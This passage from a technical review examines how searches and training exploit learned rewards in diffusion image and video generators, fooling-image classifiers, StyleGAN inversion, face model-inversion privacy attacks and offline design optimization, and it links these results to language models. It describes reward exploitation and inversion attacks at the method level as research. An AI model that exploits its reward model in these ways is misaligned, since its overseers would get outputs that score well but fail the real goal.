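Guidance steers an image while the generator is still making it. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) does this without the reward's gradient. At each denoising step, it generates a few possible final images, usually four or eight, scores them, and moves the current state in the direction that should raise the expected reward fastest.

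They prove that a push of strength λ has these effects in the ideal case:

gain in expected reward = λΓ

KL divergence = λ²Γ / 2

Here Γ measures how strongly the expected reward responds to the push, and the KL divergence is computed over the whole path from noise to image. If Γ stays roughly constant, doubling λ doubles the gain but quadruples the KL divergence. The gain is then √(2Γ · KL), the same square-root form as the Gaussian limit on reward described earlier.

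Takakura and colleagues compared their guidance method with SVDD, which generates several candidates at each denoising step and selects one by expected reward. The prompt was "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", and results were averaged over 32 images. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, guidance raised ImageReward from −0.39 to 0.86, while SVDD reached 0.68. On FLUX, a newer generator, guidance raised it from 0.05 to 1.66, while SVDD reached 0.92. For PickScore on Stable Diffusion, the methods nearly tied, at 21.90 and 21.84.

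Guidance reached higher rewards in this comparison, which doesn't report running times or held-out scores. A separate test optimized a "blueness" reward and used ImageReward as a held-out score for how well the image matched the prompt. The image should show a yellow lion, so making it bluer worsens the match. Adding a term for the base model's probability gave higher ImageReward scores at the same blueness, as regularization theory would predict.

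*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using the same number of images and reported held-out scores. Its method, TRI-TSMC, generates a batch of images and trains a small network to steer later batches toward denoising paths similar to those that scored well. A limit on KL divergence keeps each update small. Like SES, TRI-TSMC uses reward scores but not reward gradients.

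In the next table, ImageReward is the optimized reward. HPS is a held-out model of human preferences, and GenEval measures how often the image contains what the prompt asks for.

| Method | Images generated | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8, in two batches of 4 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

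TRI-TSMC scored slightly higher than best-of-8 on ImageReward but lower on both held-out tests. On GenEval, it did no better than best-of-4. We would expect this if steering had begun to exploit ImageReward, although TRI-TSMC still did much better than the untouched model on every measure.

The scoring may explain some of the difference. The paper reports the best HPS score among 8 images for best-of-8 but among 4 for TRI-TSMC, which gives best-of-8 more chances at a high score. If the gap is real, it arose without reward gradients, so learning from earlier rounds may be enough to make a search exploit the reward sooner.

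### A video reward model that reads latents

Decoding a video just to score it is slow, so some developers train reward models that score the generator's latents directly, much as RE-Control's value function scores a language model's hidden states. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained such a reward model for Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video generator. They froze the reward model and used its gradient to update the generator's weights. Their experiments therefore show how a latent reward model fails, but not how quickly a search over a single video would exploit it.

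With no other constraint, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like artifacts by update 24 and collapsed by update 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor by also continuing to train the generator on real videos in the usual way. The next table shows the results. The motion score is the percentage of test videos with substantial movement, and imaging quality measures problems such as blur. The last two columns give the reward model's average scores for 256 real and 256 generated latents.

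| Update | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Real latents | Generated latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20 out of 72 while the reward kept rising. A held-out measure of how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame also rose, from 96.35 to 97.59, because the subject changes less in a still video. A held-out measure can therefore improve through the same exploit that raises the reward.

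The reward model scored generated latents above real ones even before the first update. As training continued, the generated latents clustered in a separate region of the reward model's feature space, where almost everything scored highly. Real latents kept roughly the same average score, so the reward model had not just started scoring everything higher.

How fast this happens with an anchor is less certain. Elsewhere the paper reports that after 500 updates against a fixed reward, motion was unchanged but imaging quality had fallen by eight points. A plot of an anchored run, which may be a different run, shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. A fixed reward did not improve the videos in any of these reports, but the reports differ on how the videos got worse.

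Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent rewards are easy to exploit: the inputs are continuous, there is no decoder between the generator and the reward model, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately or include a reward model that scores finished video. The reward model also shares its early layers with the generator, so updates to the generator can change how the reward model processes a latent, which can't happen in a search over one video with fixed weights.

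### Updating the reward model during training

CORE retrains the last layers of the reward model as the generator changes. Before each generator update, those layers take ten training steps on new generated videos and on pairs of real videos, one better than the other. The loss is

L = E[ log(1 + e^(g − b)) ] + 0.5 E[ log(1 + e^(w − b)) ]

where b, w and g are the scores of the better real video, the worse real video and the generated one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to two pairs. The comparison between real videos is there so that the reward model learns quality as well as how to spot generated videos.

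Updating the reward model was not enough by itself. In two runs that also gave the generator a fixed target score, the motion score rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to 17 by update 450 in one run and to 19 by update 750 in the other.

CORE therefore also caps the generator's reward at the score of a real video for the same prompt. Generated videos reached this cap on 44% of updates. In a test of 100 updates, the cap kept the motion score at 69, compared with 57 for a fixed target. An additional term keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real one.

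With all these parts, CORE avoided collapse for 600 updates. In the main results, it averaged 84.05 over six quality measures, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. The whole increase came from motion, as the average of the other five measures fell from 84.1 to 83.5. Two further runs of the full method, listed in the appendix, averaged 81.0 and 81.4, so the evidence that CORE prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

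### What carries over to language models?

The step counts in these experiments probably don't carry over to language models. An image generator can display whatever its latents contain, including a texture no camera would record, but a language model has to choose real tokens, which can destroy an exploit or break the text.

The penalty on noise doesn't carry over directly to language models either, because it relies on knowing that an image generator's starting noise is Gaussian. Researchers would have to estimate the distribution of a language model's hidden states, and a search could exploit errors in that estimate too.

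The failure of latent reward models is more relevant, at least to methods such as RE-Control, whose value function also never trains on the states the search produces. The equivalent of CORE would be to generate text from the edited states, score it with the original reward model and retrain the value function on the results. Stopping each search once its estimate reached the level of a good ordinary response would also help.

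Learning between rounds also helps when the search is over discrete tokens. Wang and colleagues tested TRI-TSMC on a diffusion language model, with a reward based partly on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model. With 48 samples in total, TRI-TSMC lowered perplexity to 29.8, compared with 44.1 for best-of-48 and 104.4 for the unmodified model. Its text was also less varied, and repetition is one easy way to lower perplexity. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.833, compared with 0.904 for best-of-48.

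## Does searching inside a generative model keep results realistic?

Searching over an image generator's internal code usually produces more realistic pictures than searching over raw pixels. But a realistic picture can still score too high, and some codes produce pictures that the generator would never make on its own. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers rather than reward models. In that case, the proxy reward is the classifier's confidence that a picture shows, for example, a lion, and the true quality is whether people see a lion.

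### From pixels to codes

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that the image classifier AlexNet would label with high confidence. Gradient ascent on the pixels produced mostly unrecognizable pictures that AlexNet labeled with 99.99% confidence. They also tried an evolutionary search, which changes pictures at random and keeps the ones that score best. When the search changed each pixel independently, AlexNet's median confidence over 1,000 classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes.

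They then ran the evolutionary search over small networks that draw regular patterns, which people had already used to breed recognizable pictures of objects. Median confidence rose to 88.1% after only 5,000 generations, but viewers who didn't know the intended class would rarely have guessed it. Searching a space that contained recognizable pictures made exploits easier to find. However, these networks had not learned from photographs, so nothing made realistic pictures more common than strange ones.

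The hopeful argument therefore depends on a trained generator. If most of its codes give plausible pictures, a search over codes should run into fewer exploits than a search over pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tried this with a generator that had learned to rebuild photographs from a classifier's hidden activations. Their search looked for the code y that maximizes

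Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the picture, Φ is the classifier's score for the chosen class and λ is 0.005. The program also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs. The resulting pictures looked almost real, and the clipping improved them substantially.

A trained generator clearly helped, but so did human judgment. The researchers chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by looking at the pictures. They found no correlation between a picture's score and how recognizable it was, so they could not have found good settings from the score alone.

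Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain mathematically why searching codes helps. Let J be the matrix that records how each image value changes with each number in the code, and let g be the score's gradient with respect to the image. A small gradient step on the code changes the image by about

η J Jᵀ g

This change includes only directions in which the generator can move its output. If the generator is linear and its codes are standard Gaussian, J Jᵀ is the covariance Σ of its outputs, so the image moves in the same direction as selection did in the two-number example.

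Peng and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient lies in directions the generator can follow, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto those directions. A random gradient would score about √(k/d) for a code of k numbers and an image of d values, or 0.06 for 512 numbers and 150,528 values. At 0.06, 99.7% of the gradient's squared length would lie outside those directions. Gradients from ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random.

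The small part that remained was still enough to raise the classifier's confidence steadily during the search. The filter removes changes that would look like static, but it doesn't guarantee that a realistic face belongs to the right person.

### Codes that the generator would never sample

Inverting a generator means finding a code that reproduces a given picture. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) did this with StyleGAN, a generator trained on photographs of human faces. StyleGAN turns a random vector into a second vector of 512 numbers, called w, and normally feeds the same w to 18 layers of the network. When the researchers searched for a single w, the reproductions were poor. They then gave each layer its own vector, which enlarged the search space to 9,216 numbers. Ordinary samples fill only a small part of this larger space, known as W+.

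In W+, the face generator could reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The next table gives the remaining reconstruction error and the distance from the average face's code for searches that started at that code. The test set had only 25 pictures.

| Picture | Reconstruction error | Distance from average code |
|---|---|---|
| Human face | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cat | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dog | 0.922 | 74.78 |
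| Car | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Painting | 3.530 | 103.61 |

The codes for non-face pictures lay more than twice as far from the average as those for faces, and they were much harder to edit. Averaging the codes of two faces gave a convincing intermediate face, but blending the codes of two non-face pictures failed, and the outlines of human faces sometimes appeared partway through. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produce a face and the later layers cover it.

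A W+ code has enough freedom to match any photograph, including a damaged one, so the search can produce an incomplete face. When a photograph was missing the nose, the search did not fill it in.

One remedy is to add a penalty such as λ‖w − w̄‖² to the search, where w̄ is the average code. At the distances in the table, this penalty is about seven times as large for a car as for a face. A search can also penalize differences among the 18 vectors, which are identical in an ordinary sample. Stronger penalties keep the code easier to edit but make the reproduction less exact. The penalty also has to suit the space. In the diffusion experiments by Tang and colleagues, pulling the noise toward its most probable value would have ruined the images.

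According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the successor Image2StyleGAN++ also optimizes the noise that StyleGAN uses for fine detail, which improves its reproductions of photographs. When the goal is a high reward instead, optimizing the noise as well gives the search more room to leave the generator's normal range.

### Reconstructed faces under a second judge

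Model inversion applies this kind of search to a classifier that recognizes people. It adjusts a face generator's latent code until the classifier identifies the generated face as a chosen person. The face may then reveal what that person looks like. Researchers usually count the result as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same photographs, also identifies the face as that person.

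Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked 27 such experiments in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The table gives five of the experiments, all using gradient-based methods. The last column is calculated from the error rates they report.

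| Method and generator's training images | Second classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Accepted images that Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, Flickr photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, Flickr photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% | 65% |
| IF-GMI, artistic portraits | 72.5% | 1.6% | 98% |
| PLG-MI, celebrity photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% | 26% |
| KED-MI, Flickr photographs | 42.5% | 38.1% | 60% |

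With the generator of artistic portraits, the search still satisfied the second classifier most of the time, but Gemini accepted almost none of the results. Part of that gap may come from Gemini rejecting painted likenesses because of their style, but many of the realistic faces in the photograph results were exploits too. Far more of the successes were real when the generator was trained on photographs similar to those used to train the classifier.

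A second classifier is a weak check because it can share the first one's errors. In the PPA test, it accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, but only 0.9% of the ordinary photographs to which Ho and colleagues had randomly assigned names. Some of the rejected reconstructions may have resembled the target more than those photographs did, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

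Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected. In another comparison with human judgments, the false acceptance rate was 15% for Gemini and 44% for the second classifier. Most of the rates measured against Gemini are well above 44%, so the exact amount of inflation is uncertain.

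BREP-MI, which searches without gradients, produced false successes about as often as gradient methods did. It receives only the name that the classifier predicts, with no confidence score. In a test on celebrity faces, the second classifier accepted 80.9% of BREP-MI's reconstructions and Gemini accepted 72.9%. By the same calculation as in the table, about 26% of the apparent successes were false. Three gradient methods attacking the same type of classifier, with generators trained on celebrity photographs, had rates of 20%, 26% and 29%. Ho and colleagues didn't match the methods' query budgets, so the result is weak evidence about speed, but it suggests that using gradients was not the main cause of the false successes.

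The classifier under attack also matters. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) scored the same reconstructions with the standard second classifier and with an adversarially trained version.

| Classifier that the search optimized | Photographs | Standard judge accepts | Adversarially trained judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
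| Ordinary | FaceScrub | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarially trained | FaceScrub | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as ground truth. They argue that an adversarially trained classifier relies more on visible features, so its gradients lead toward a recognizable face. Their plots support this, as the gradients from these classifiers trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found a related pattern in three privacy defenses, where the models that revealed less were also easier to fool with tiny changes to an image. Still, two adversarially trained classifiers may agree partly because they share errors, and no human judged the results.

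*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. People accepted 53% to 61% of the reconstructions, depending on the dataset. The standard judge is still in use despite these findings. *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) measures attack accuracy with a second classifier and adds two measures of distance from the real photographs.

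### Designing molecules, proteins and robots

Researchers in biology and engineering face the same problem when they have old measurements but can't afford new ones. They train a network to predict how well a design works, search for a design with a high predicted score, and only then test it. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) runs several such searches on eight tasks. It checks the results against known measurements or a simulation on six tasks, and against a separate learned model on the molecule and superconductor tasks.

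Gradient ascent started from the 128 best designs in the data and took 200 steps. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, repeatedly sampled designs from a Gaussian and refitted it to those with the highest learned scores. Each search submitted 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The score scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Best design in the data | CMA-ES | Gradient ascent | Conservative model |
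|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.953 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.085 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Neural network design | 0.436 | 0.985 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 1.214 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 1.000 | 0.604 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

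Gradient ascent beat CMA-ES on five tasks and lost on three. On the ant robot, it started with good designs and made them much worse, as we would expect if it had exploited the learned score. CMA-ES did far better there, though its results varied widely between runs. On the drug molecule, both searches ended well below the best design already in the data.

These comparisons are close to the test needed here, because both searches optimize a learned score and a separate measurement checks the result. However, they don't report the learned scores or use the same number of evaluations for both searches. They also report only the best of 128 designs, so it's unclear how many of the others were exploits.

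The last column uses conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, the program starts from designs x in the data and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current score f, ending at designs x′. It then minimizes

½ E[(f(x) − y)²] + α ( E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)] )

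where y is the measured quality. The first term fits the data. The second lowers the score of designs that gradient ascent finds and raises the score of real ones. With a large enough α, and under assumptions about how smooth the functions are, the learned score of the designs found this way is on average no higher than their true quality.

The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region that training corrected. The conservative model beat the best design in the data on all eight tasks. But it did worse than plain gradient ascent on superconductors, so lowering scores can also discourage real improvements.

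One task in the 2021 experiments was to make a protein fluoresce more brightly. Gradient ascent and the conservative model both scored 0.864, compared with 0.789 for the best protein in the data and 0.054 for CMA-ES. The scores came from another learned model, and four other methods scored 0.865, so the task hardly separated the better methods.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already tried a simpler version of this remedy in their 2014 work on fooling images. After they retrained an ImageNet classifier to recognize fooling images, its median confidence in newly evolved ones fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help a classifier of handwritten digits.

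Recent papers still describe such exploits, both in gradient ascent (*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, 2026) and in evolutionary search (*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, 2026). *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that some newer methods train a generative model to produce promising designs instead of optimizing a score directly.

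Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a learned score needs to rank the best designs above the rest, and doesn't need to predict exact values. They bound the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly by

training error + model complexity + 3 √( log(1/δ) / 2m ) + Δ

where m is the number of measured designs, 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds, and Δ measures how much the ranking error differs between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for the search. With 20,000 designs and 95% confidence, the third term is only 0.026. Δ can be far larger, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

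Lyu and colleagues' ranking method outperformed twenty others. But reward models already learn from rankings, through the Bradley–Terry loss, and searches still exploit them. Lyu and colleagues also identify cases where the best designs are so far from the data that no method can avoid overoptimistic predictions without new measurements.
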